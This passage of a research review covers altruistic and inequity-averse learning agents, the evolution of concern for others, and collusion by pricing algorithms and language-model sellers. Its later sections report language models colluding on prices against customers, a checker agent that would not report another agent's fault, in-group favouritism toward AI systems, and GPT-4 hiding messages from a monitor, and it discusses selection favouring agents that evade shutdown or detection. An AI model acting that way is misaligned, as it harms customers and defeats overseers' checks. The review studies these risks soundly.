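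The researchers chose the settings using three training runs, then trained each kind of agent in eight new runs. Every agent saw the whole map. Among the agents with estimated rewards in the table, the benevolent ones use the policy update, while the inequity-averse ones use the reward together with the forecast of future returns described earlier.

| Agents | Clean Up, five agents: collective return | Poorest agent | Commons Harvest, seven agents: collective return | Poorest agent |
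|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Escape Room, where the best possible total is 17, the two kinds of agent with estimated rewards averaged about 16 and 17.

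In Clean Up, benevolent agents with estimated rewards shared the apples more evenly than the productive but very unequal group with true rewards. However, the two poorest benevolent agents with estimated rewards still did 89% of the cleaning, where an equal split would be 40%. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards each ate about a fifth of the apples, and their two poorest did 51% of the cleaning. This group's total was about 12% below the highest group's, which is well within the variation between runs.

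This comparison does not establish that estimated rewards are better for cooperation than true ones, because the inequity-averse agents with estimates also had the forecast, which doubled their total, and those with true rewards did not. In groups of three, true rewards did better, with 820 apples to 664. In groups of seven, agents with true rewards gathered 345, and agents with estimates but no forecast gathered 1,069. These two kinds of agent had nearly the same information, since the estimates in Clean Up were almost perfect. But tuning had given the agents with estimates a penalty for being ahead that was more than three times as heavy, which may explain much of the difference.

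An agent can know how others are doing and still not know whose turn it is to work. In Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each, while the other two earned 10. Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent keep a record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes and discount its own gains if it had been ahead. With this change, five inequity-averse agents shared the work of pulling the lever in all eight runs, and even the worst-off agent gained 1.3 per episode.

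However, the total fell from 17 to 13, because the door opens at the first step without wasted effort only if exactly three of the five agents pull. Each agent pulled with probability 0.35, so if they chose independently, exactly three would pull with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matches how often exactly three pulled. In a similar group of benevolent agents, a shared record of true returns did not help either.

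### Why inequity aversion failed in Commons Harvest

The inequity-averse agents with true rewards did far worse than selfish ones in Commons Harvest. Hughes and colleagues had found in 2018 that envy could help there, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | 2018 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the group | 5 | 7 |
| Envious agents needed or used | One was enough to help | All seven were inequity-averse |
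| What each agent saw | A 15-by-15 window | The whole map |
| Learning algorithm | A3C | PPO |
| Result | More apples, but heavy losses to fines | Almost no harvest, with extreme fines in some runs |

The average of −1,935 is a poor guide to a typical run. Its margin is ±4,576, which is what eight runs would give if seven ended near zero and one near −15,500. Agents in that one run would have hit each other about 300 times per episode, while agents in the others would have almost stopped harvesting. The failure was therefore general, but fighting on that scale was probably rare.

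Mohamed and colleagues suggest that inequity aversion works less well in larger groups because each agent has more others to fall behind, but they did not isolate the cause. The fines, which were the same in both experiments, are another possible cause. A hit puts the target 50 further behind everyone else, so an envious target has a strong reason to fire back. If only one agent in the group is envious, the others don't have this reason, and its fines can discourage overharvesting without starting a cycle of retaliation.

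Benevolent agents with true rewards gathered three times as many apples as selfish agents, but one agent took about 560 of the 657. Reward estimates were less accurate in this game because the large fines dominated what the reward model learned. Agents using the estimates had a smaller harvest but a Nash welfare of 36, compared with 6 for agents with true rewards and 30 for selfish agents. This is weak evidence that concern for others improved welfare, because agents that only rescaled their own rewards and ignored everyone else reached 42.

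### When agents see less or want different things

Mohamed and colleagues also restricted each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window. In Clean Up, benevolent agents with estimated rewards gathered about 1,280 apples, as many as before, but inequity-averse agents gathered none. Their reward estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 or higher with the true rewards. The problem was the forecast, which had to estimate the value of parts of the map that the agent could not see.

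Without the forecast, the inequity-averse agents gathered 111 apples. Those with true rewards gathered 573 without the forecast and none with it. The agents easily recognised what another agent had just received but struggled to judge its prospects. An inequity-averse agent reacts to a mistaken forecast as if it were a real gap between agents, whereas the mistake only adds noise to a benevolent agent's policy update.

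In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up earned 2 per apple instead of 1. The other three could not see this difference, because each used a model that predicted what an apple would be worth to itself. This did little harm, and among inequity-averse agents, the poorest earned more with estimated rewards (224) than with true ones (117).

The test was lenient, though, because agents with true rewards did not act on the difference either. Equal returns would require the two agents who earn 2 per apple to eat half as many as the others. They ate about as many and earned about twice the return. The method does not work for agents that earn rewards for entirely different events, since neither has experienced what the other is rewarded for.

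### Reading motives from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its actions, which is harder when the agent cares about others. A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may enjoy passing them, or may want the colleague to finish the soup. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two motives by observing each agent with different partners. An altruistic cook will adjust to what each colleague wants instead of passing onions to everyone.

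They assume that an agent maximises its own reward plus *a* times the average of the others' rewards. With two agents, λ = *a*/(1 + *a*). If *a* is negative, the agent wants to harm the others. They prove that an observer can recover *a* exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to a constant, if every agent appears in two groups whose other members make the game unfold in sufficiently different ways. Three groups can be enough if they are drawn from a pool with one more agent than each group needs. The proof also assumes that agents choose better actions more often, with a known, shared degree of randomness, and that an agent's *a* is the same whoever its partners are.

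The practical method first estimates the agents' policies from recorded games, then rates each possible set of rewards by how close to optimal those policies would be under those rewards. In random three-player games, the error in the estimates of a was 0.024 with recordings of four groups and 0.352 with recordings of one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Another version of the method, which computes equilibria directly, had an error of only 0.059 with one group.

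They then simulated a kitchen with three mildly hostile cooks, two of whom work each shift. From recordings of all three pairs, they estimated what each cook wanted and built an artificial partner with an adjustable *a*. Raising *a* helped the remaining cook almost as much as it did with a partner that knew the true rewards. With an earlier method, raising *a* did not help the cook and sometimes did harm, because the partner was promoting the wrong rewards.

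The recordings came from simulated agents that fit the model, so these results are weak evidence about people. The simulated cooks also knew each other's rewards from the start. An observer can use the method to learn the cooks' rewards, but it does not explain how the cooks could have learned each other's.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) describes agents that help another agent without estimating rewards. They try to give it more choices, since options are useful for most goals. More choices do not guarantee the other agent a higher reward, and the method failed under some settings.

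### Rewards without a common scale

Even an agent that knows another agent's rewards exactly has no natural unit for comparing them with its own, because multiplying all of a selfish agent's rewards by ten doesn't change which policies are best for it. A weighted sum of the agents' rewards nevertheless treats them as if they were measured in the same unit.

Suppose agents A and B both have λ = 0.5 and play the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, but B's designer multiplies every reward by ten. The table shows each agent's weighted sum.

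| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 16.5 | 25 |
| A defects | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| B cooperates | 16.5 | 2.5 |
| B defects | 25 | 5.5 |

A cooperates and B defects, whatever the other does. Both give equal weight to each other's rewards, but B exploits A because of the units its designer chose.

The fairness methods partly solve this problem. Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's outcomes using the lowest and highest it has reached, so the result depends on its past luck. With logarithms, multiplying B's returns by ten only adds a constant to the objective and doesn't change either agent's choices, but where zero is set still matters. An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own experience measures everyone in its own units. In the example, both agents would then cooperate, but they would also cooperate if B really did gain ten times as much as A.

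Villin and Dimitrakakis put the agents' rewards on a common scale by assuming that all agents are equally random in their choices. If one agent chooses more consistently than the others, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that this agent has larger rewards. This also changes the estimates of a, because a is a weight on those rewards.

### Exaggerated needs

If an agent relies on what its partner reports, the partner can gain by lying. An agent with λ = 0.1 defects in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. If its partner claims that all its own payoffs are six times as large as they are, the agent in effect gives its own payoff a weight of 0.9 and the partner's true payoff a weight of 0.6. The ratio is the same at λ = 0.4, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. A slightly larger exaggeration makes cooperation strictly better by the agent's weighted sum, and the partner can then defect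 against it.

Which lie helps a partner depends on the agent's objective. A benevolent agent gives more to a partner that claims to gain a lot from each apple, while an inequity-averse agent, or one that maximises Nash welfare, gives more to a partner that claims to have little.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), two agents divide items without knowing what each item is worth to the other. Unlike selfish agents, agents that both maximise the sum of their rewards benefit from telling each other their true values, because the best division depends on those values.

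One remedy is to rely on actions that lower a person's own payoff when faked. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs after watching each of them choose between options. People may mislead the robot, but they lose payoff whenever they choose an option they do not prefer. A companion paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, shows that people reveal their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work. For example, suppose that a person loses 0.2 per round by pretending and later receives help worth 5. Pretending leaves the person better off if they work for 10 rounds before the robot helps, because they lose only 2, but worse off if they work for 30, because they lose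 6.

Another remedy is to design the rules so that agents do best by being honest. *COBRA* (2025) considers agents that misdescribe what they offer so that a learner will choose them more often, and calls a learning algorithm incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is an equilibrium. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends such conditions to agents that report repeatedly. Honesty must be the best choice at every date, even for an agent that can lie and then adapt its later actions to the lie. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) assumes that others can verify what an agent observes, and leaves misreporting as an open problem.

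Work on deception between learning agents has mostly studied signals other than an agent's report of its own reward. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) calls deception among agents that reshape each other's rewards unexplored. In *PIMbot* (2023), a robot manipulates others by sending them false incentive rewards, which they accept without checking. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a case where one drone is another's only source of information and can misstate the value of its targets. None of these set-ups has an agent misreport its own reward to a partner that values that reward, which is the case that matters most for other-regarding agents.

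Agents that estimate rewards from observed outcomes can ignore false reports, but a partner can still mislead them by how it acts. For example, it could leave apples uneaten to look poor to an inequity-averse agent, though it would have to give up those apples.

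## Whether concern for others survives competition

Owners tend to copy agents that earn high rewards and drop those that earn low ones. This process may remove an agent that gives up reward to help its partner, even when everyone was better off with that agent present. Concern for others lasts only if it ends up increasing the agent's own reward. This can happen in a Stag Hunt, where a prosocial agent's willingness to hunt stag leads its partner to learn to hunt stag too.

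### Letting preferences evolve

Economists study this question by separating what agents want from what they earn. Each agent has fixed preferences and chooses the action it prefers, but its material payoff alone determines how many copies of it appear in the next generation. A population is stable if a few newcomers with different preferences would earn less than the residents. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1998) used this method to compare altruists with selfish players.

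Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews the field and gives a game that works well as an example. Two agents choose efforts x and y, and the first earns

(10 + ky)x − x².

If k is positive, each agent's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork. If k is negative, each agent's effort makes the other's less productive, as when two people fish in the same lake. An agent with weight λ on its partner's payoff does best to choose

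x = ½ × [10 + ky/(1 − λ)].

The table gives the payoff to a single newcomer in a population of selfish agents under two conditions. In the first, its partner can see the newcomer's weight and adjusts to it. In the second, the partner cannot see the weight and plays as it would against another selfish agent.

| Newcomer | Teamwork (k = 0.5), weight visible | Teamwork, weight hidden | Fishing (k = −0.5), weight visible | Fishing, weight hidden |
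|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, λ = 0 | 44.44 | 44.44 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Caring, λ = 0.25 | 44.63 | 44.14 | 15.70 | 15.89 |
| Spiteful, λ = −0.25 | 44.04 | 44.33 | 16.07 | 15.96 |

In the teamwork game, the caring newcomer works harder than a selfish agent would. A partner that can anticipate this also works harder, and the newcomer gains more from that response than it loses through its own extra effort. In the fishing game, a partner takes more fish if it sees that the newcomer is caring and holds back if it sees that the newcomer is spiteful. In Alger's own example, a more spiteful newcomer, with λ = −1, also earns more than the selfish residents. Bester and Güth likewise found that the survival of altruism depends on whether the players' actions reinforce or offset each other.

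When weights are visible, the stable weight in this game is λ = k/2. At that weight, an agent's concern for its partner changes its effort by exactly as much as the partner's response makes worthwhile. In the teamwork game, selection therefore favors some concern for others, with λ = 0.25, and everyone earns 46.9 instead of 44.4, though agents with λ = 0.5 would earn 50. In the fishing game, selection favors spite, with λ = −0.25, and everyone's payoff falls from 16 to 15.6.

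When weights are hidden, the partner's action doesn't depend on the newcomer's preferences, so concern for others lowers the newcomer's payoff whenever it leads the newcomer away from its best reply in material terms. Selection therefore favours agents that play an equilibrium of the material game, but these agents need not be selfish. If everyone in a Stag Hunt already hunts stag, prosocial agents do too and earn as much as anyone else, so selection does not remove them.

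### Recognising one's own kind

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains less from letting its partner see how much it weighs the partner's return, because a selfish partner defects regardless. An agent that cooperates only with others like itself can do better. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 3 when it meets another of its kind and 1 against a selfish agent, which is also what selfish agents earn against each other. A few such agents could therefore spread through a selfish population.

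They don't need to recognise each other often. Suppose each independently learns its partner's type only 10% of the time, cooperates when it recognises its own type, and defects otherwise. When two of them meet, each earns 1.29 on average, which is still more than the 1 from mutual defection. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) reports that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that a strict equilibrium such as mutual defection can become unstable even if agents very rarely see each other's preferences. Pardo adds that this result holds when the rare signal fully reveals the partner's preferences. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often the signal arrives.

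If 1% of the population are newcomers and a signal identifies an agent's type correctly 55% of the time, only about 1.2% of the agents it marks as newcomers really are. An agent that relied on this signal to decide when to cooperate would nearly always be cooperating with a defector. Convincing fake signals would do similar damage, since an agent that gives the right signal and then defects earns 5.

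Concern can also survive without any signal if similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. Suppose a rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r. It earns 3r on average, which is more than the surrounding defectors' 1 when r is above one third. Once cooperators are common, a rare defector earns r + 5(1 − r), which is less than the cooperators' 3 only when r is above one half, so they can keep it out only above that level.

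### Evolving the rewards of learning agents

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let agents' social objective evolve in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, whereas Hughes and colleagues had earlier chosen one by hand, inequity aversion. The results depended on both how agents were grouped and which unit selection copied.

Each agent had a policy network that chose its actions and a reward network, with only two hidden units, that turned all five players' recent rewards into an extra reward for the agent. The policy learned from the sum of this extra reward and the environment's reward. The researchers kept 50 policies and drew five players for each episode. Over a longer timescale, they copied the more successful networks with small random changes. They judged success by apples and fines alone, so an agent could not succeed merely by giving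 itself a large extra reward.

They compared several ways of grouping the agents and selecting their reward networks.

| Grouping | Reward networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total return of about 0 in Clean Up and 400 in Commons Harvest |
| Random | One per agent, selected on that agent's return | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in Commons Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better than random groups without reward networks |
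| Cooperators with cooperators | One per agent, selected on that agent's return | Very high returns |
| Random | One shared by the group, selected on the group's total | About as high as with cooperative grouping |

When each agent had its own reward network and agents were grouped at random, selection worked against concern for others. A free-rider finishes ahead of every contributor in its group, as in the fund that doubles contributions, so selection on individual returns favours free-riding. Grouping agents by how cooperative they are removes most of that advantage, because a free-rider is soon grouped with other free-riders. In Clean Up, the researchers ranked agents by how much they had cleaned in the previous episode. This ranking provides a reliable signal of cooperativeness, which agents outside a simulation may not have.

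The shared reward networks did not need the signal. In each episode, five different policies used the same reward network. The researchers still selected policies on individual returns, but selected reward networks on the group's total return. A reward network that encouraged free-riding would encourage it in every member of the group, so it could not benefit from more generous networks. Because reward networks and policies evolved separately, each reward network also had to work with many different policies.

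Different kinds of concern evolved in the two games. In Clean Up, Wang and colleagues interpret the evolved network as simply treating other agents' rewards as rewarding. In Commons Harvest, the network combined two large weights of opposite sign, and they suggest this may have helped keep others from overharvesting. Networks that used forecasts of the players' future returns did worse than those that used past rewards, probably because the forecasts were poor early in training.

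The experiment is good evidence that a designer who controls selection can produce concern for others without specifying its form. It is much weaker evidence that this concern would survive among agents with separate owners. An owner who could replace the shared reward network with a selfish one would gain from doing so, and the experiment did not allow this. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly.

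### When agents choose their partners

If all agents avoid defectors, partner choice might protect cooperators without a designer sorting the agents. Earlier work had found that partner choice could lead even a population of purely selfish learners to cooperate. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested partner choice in populations whose learners have different goals.

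The researchers tested nine types of agent: a selfish type, four prosocial types from their earlier two-player experiments (utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness), and four antisocial types with the opposite rewards. Each of the nine populations had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each other type. In every episode, each agent saw the others' last moves, chose one of them as a partner, and played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Over 30,000 episodes, the agents learned whom to choose and how to play.

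Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, around 70% of the time, and had some of the highest payoffs for the worse-off player in each pair, at about 1.5. Populations with a deontological majority did worse, cooperating about 60% of the time. The deontological agents themselves almost always cooperated, but they often chose partners that exploited them. They are penalised for defecting against a cooperator, and they learned that the safest way to avoid this penalty was to choose a partner that had defected in its last move. These partners were often the anti-utilitarian agent, which tries to minimise the pair's total payoff, and the aggressive agent, which is rewarded for every defection.

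The deontological type had the lowest game payoffs overall, though it scored well on its own objective. Prosocial agents in general earned less than selfish and antisocial ones. In the population with a selfish majority, selfish agents often chose partners that were easy to exploit, and most other types chose selfish partners about as often as other partners. Partner choice therefore did little to isolate defectors. It can isolate them only if agents prefer cooperative partners, and several of these types did not.

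Selfish learners mostly defected in every population except the one with an equality majority, where they cooperated almost 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues conclude that equality agents can steer selfish ones towards cooperation. That is plausible, since an agent rewarded for equal payoffs benefits from matching its partner's move. But the equality agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, and cooperation in that population was unstable.

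None of these agents reproduced, so the experiment shows only which agents would have had an advantage at first if owners had copied the top earners. Deontological agents would probably have disappeared first. The aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents would then have lost their best source of income, so their high earnings don't guarantee that they would have taken over.

### Selection among AI systems

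Some researchers extend the argument to AI systems in general and expect competition to favour selfish ones. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, since developers build many variants, base new systems on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

Proponents next argue that companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals will adopt the most effective agents they can get. An agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so it will sometimes lose. Agents that are hard to switch off will also last longer. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own design to the detriment of others, whether or not the system intends this. Proponents accept that evolution can produce altruism,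 but they doubt that AI development offers the right conditions. They propose countering selection by designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation.

Selection will occur if the three conditions hold, but they don't determine which traits it will favour. Wang and colleagues obtained selfish or cooperative agents from the same games by changing how they grouped agents and what they selected. Buyers and regulators can likewise make rule-breaking unprofitable if they can detect it. If they can't, a system that only appears useful may spread as fast as a useful one.

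Visibility could also favour concern for others. Developers can in principle let outsiders inspect an agent's code or training objective, which people cannot do with their own motives. In a game like the teamwork example, an agent with verified concern for its partner would then earn more than a selfish one. But an owner could change the agent after the inspection, and in a game like the fishing example the same openness would reward spite. The models also don't fully address the worry about AI, because their agents evolve concern for players whose behaviour affects the agents' own payoffs. This kind of selection would not protect people who have no such influence over a system.

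### Games between owners

Owners can compare learning agents in advance and deploy the one they expect to earn the most, without waiting for selection to act. Clifton and Riché call this a learning game, in which each owner picks a learning algorithm before play starts. The algorithms then learn and act in the underlying game, and each owner's payoff is the average reward their agent collects.

Two agents can eventually reach a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game without their algorithms being a learning equilibrium. An owner might still have done better with an algorithm that learned something else, or that exploited its partner while the partner was learning.

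The Coins results of Lerer and Peysakhovich, described earlier, give a rough idea of how such choices could play out. Against a conditional cooperator, a selfish agent earns 32, another conditional cooperator earns 63 and an unconditional cooperator earns 65. Selfish agents therefore cannot invade a population of conditional cooperators, but unconditional cooperators can, because they never punish by mistake. A selfish agent earns 109 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 45% of the population, a rare selfish agent earns more than they do, so selfish agents can spread again.

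Clifton and Riché's own algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, punishes partners for departing from an agreed way of learning to cooperate, as described earlier. To detect a departure, the agent fits two models to the partner's moves, one that assumes the partner is keeping to the agreement and one that allows any behaviour. If the second model fits clearly better, the agent spends one episode playing a policy trained to minimise its partner's reward.

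The owner has to decide how much evidence the agent needs before it punishes. A strict agent punishes on weak evidence, so it sometimes punishes a partner that is cooperating, while a lenient agent gives its partner room to cheat. To measure this, Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that simulates the agent's test and defects whenever it predicts the test will miss the defection. The table shows part of their results for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 4,000 rounds, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. In these results, the exploiter assumes it faces a lenient agent. The table lists the first owner's average payoff first.

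| First owner's choice | Second owner deploys strict tit-for-tat | Second owner deploys the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Lenient tit-for-tat | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |

No single pair of choices is stable. The exploiter does slightly better than strict tit-for-tat against a lenient agent, but if the second owner deploys the exploiter, the first owner does better with a strict agent. When both agents are strict, the first owner does better by switching to a lenient one. In the equilibrium that Clifton and Riché calculated from their full set of options, the first owner chooses the lenient agent 88% of the time and the second owner deploys the exploiter 12% of the time. The owners average −1.23 and −1.08, respectively. The exact percentages mean little, because some of the differences used to calculate them are smaller than the standard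 errors, which are as large as 0.1.

Over longer periods, every pairing Clifton and Riché tested reached mutual cooperation, including those with exploiters. An owner who expects a long relationship therefore has little to fear from these exploiters. The result depends on both owners agreeing beforehand on what counts as cooperation, and on each agent knowing the other's rewards. Clifton and Riché acknowledge that owners would have an incentive to misstate those rewards.

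## When cooperation among agents harms outsiders

An agent that values its partner's return gives no weight to anyone else's. This makes no difference in Clean Up or Escape Room, where nobody outside the group has anything at stake. In a market, however, sellers that stop competing with each other gain at their customers' expense. This is collusion, which is cooperation where other people need the agents to compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, distinguishes collusion from two failures to cooperate: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as in the weak-link game, and conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

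We cannot tell from the agents' own rewards whether their cooperation is desirable. In Commons Harvest, agents that leave apples unpicked preserve the supply for everyone. Firms that cooperate by holding back output show the same restraint, but their customers pay more as a result.

### Two firms and their customers

Suppose that two firms each decide how much to produce, that production costs nothing, and that the price is 120 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each firm maximises its own profit plus w times its rival's. This is the usual weighted sum divided by 1 − λ, so w = λ/(1 − λ), and equal concern (λ = 0.5) means w = 1. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first firm's objective is

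(120 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + wq₂),

and its slope in q₁ is 120 − 2q₁ − (1 + w)q₂. When both firms produce the same amount q and neither wants to change it, this slope is zero, so

q = 120/(3 + w).

Consumer surplus measures what the customers gain. For each unit, it is the most a customer would have paid minus the price, and the total over all units is Q²/2 here.

| w | λ | Total output | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
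|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 68.6 | 51.4 | 3,527 | 2,351 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 |

When the firms weigh both profits equally, they gain 400 and their customers lose 1,400. The 1,000 difference is the value of units that customers wanted and the firms no longer make.

If each firm can produce only 30 or 40 units, each earns 1,800 when both produce 30 and 1,600 when both produce 40. When they differ, the firm producing 40 earns 2,000 and the other earns 1,500. Subtracting 1,500 from these profits and dividing by 100 gives 3, 1, 5 and 0, the payoffs of the familiar Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the outcome also affects customers. Whatever produces cooperation in that game also produces a cartel here, including a weight of λ = 0.4, tit-for-tat between patient firms and a contract to share enough of the profits. Inequity aversion does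 not protect the customers, because it compares the two firms only with each other.

Customers do no better than under the cartel if one firm exploits the other. If a firm with w = 1 faces a selfish rival, it stops producing, because any unit it sold would lower the pair's total profit. The rival makes 60 units and keeps the entire profit of 3,600, and consumer surplus is again 1,800.

Economists use this objective for firms whose owners, such as investment funds, also hold shares in competitors. *Free entry* (2024) plots the average weight that each of the 1,500 largest listed firms would place on the profit of another firm in its sector. The estimates for 1985 to 2017 lie roughly between w = 0.4 and w = 0.7. In the example, weights in that range would lower consumer surplus by 22% to 34%. The estimates come from ownership records, so they describe shareholders' interests, which managers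 may not act on.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Sellers can reach high prices without any concern for each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that used Q-learning to maximise their own discounted profits. In every period, each seller chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what both had charged in the previous period. The researchers measured profit gain on a scale from 0% at the competitive equilibrium to 100% when the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist. It averaged 70% to 90%, depending on how fast the sellers learned and how much they explored. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

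To rule out the possibility that prices were high only because the sellers had failed to learn, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the profit of the seller that made it. Sellers with no memory, which could not respond to a cut, priced almost competitively.

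These sellers had learned a form of conditional cooperation, which Lerer and Peysakhovich's learners rarely managed. The sellers may have succeeded because they had more practice. They kept a separate estimate for every price after every pair of past prices, and typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

Other learning algorithms mostly compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven of them, not including Q-learning, in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, and in five of the seven with it. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed close to the highest permitted. The paper also found that PPO moved towards the competitive price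 even when the products differed, so the algorithm matters as well as the market.

German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017, provide some evidence from real markets. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that margins in the two-competitor markets rose only after both competitors had adopted the software. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, a single adopter should have gained too.

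### Language models as sellers

Few firms could wait hundreds of thousands of periods for a pricing algorithm to learn, but a language model can set prices without further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two language models in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the rival was a computer program, and the sellers could not communicate, but they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. They earned nearly as much as a monopolist when the prompt repeated the emphasis on long-run profit. Prices were lower when the prompt mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, but still above the competitive level.

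Fish and colleagues then tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their prices. They rewound a run, replaced a model's notes with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The model set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. In their August 2026 revision, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting.

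In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models choose how much to produce, as in the worked example, and how much to invest in lowering their costs. When the models faced each other, they produced less than the equilibrium amount, and the price peaked at two or three times the equilibrium price (the paper gives both figures). The models made nearly optimal choices against rivals that followed the equilibrium or always chose their best reply, so their low output against each other was probably not due to an inability to choose well in this market.

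How a firm sets up a model can matter more than which model it chooses. In Bichler and colleagues' market with identical products, customers got 15% of the total surplus when two models saw the full price history and set a new price every period. Customers got 95% when the models saw only summaries of their own results and chose a random mix of prices every 25 or 50 periods.

To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differing products. Asking for a mix of prices instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the markup, but they ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely. Hiding prices is not a dependable safeguard. In one run, the rival kept returning to the top of the price range, so a model that could not see the rival's prices learned from its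 own sales that high prices were profitable. It stayed just below the top of the range and took 71% of the profit late in the run.

Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. Lee ran 11 combinations of models, each 20 times for 200 periods. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none of it, but their customers did not benefit, because the sellers had raised prices above even the monopoly level.

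In the mixed markets, some sellers exploited others within the cartel. Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled at the highest, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to new undercutting only about one time in five. This kept prices high for everyone while its rivals took much of the business.

All of these sellers were instructed to pursue their own profit, so the experiments do not test sellers that also value their rivals' profit. The worked example suggests that such sellers would collude more reliably, since they would have less reason to undercut each other.

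### Agents that favour other agents

Agents that value each other's returns could also fail the people they work for. Hammond and colleagues note that many proposals for making AI safe rely on AI systems not cooperating, for example when one system checks another's work. Suppose a checking agent earns 1 for reporting a fault, and the report lowers the other agent's return by 3. If the checker gives weight λ to the other's return and 1 − λ to its own, reporting is worthwhile only when 1 − λ > 3λ, or λ < 0.25. A checker with λ = 0.4, which secures cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, would therefore not report the fault.

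Language models may favour other AI systems even without such an objective, though the evidence is mixed. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, a 2026 study, agents divided rewards between members of their own group and another. They favoured their own group even when the two differed by little more than a label. The bias vanished when they were told the other group was entirely human, but it could persist when they were unsure whether it was.

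*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) examined how readily a model goes along with a group's opinion. The model did not discount a human consensus, but it showed its strongest in-group favouritism towards a consensus of AI systems. These effects were smaller than in people, and reasoning suppressed them. The paper cites earlier findings that models prefer text written by language models to text by people, and suggests that training agents to collaborate could strengthen the bias. Trusting another model's answer is a much smaller step than sacrificing a user's interests to help that model.

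Agents that worked against their overseers might be able to hide it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time, while an equally capable system monitored them. Because the researchers had asked GPT-4 to do this, the result isn't evidence that it would do so unprompted.

### Protecting the outsiders

A designer can include the customers in the objective. If each firm in the worked example also gives weight v to consumer surplus, it produces

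q = 120/(3 + w − 2v).

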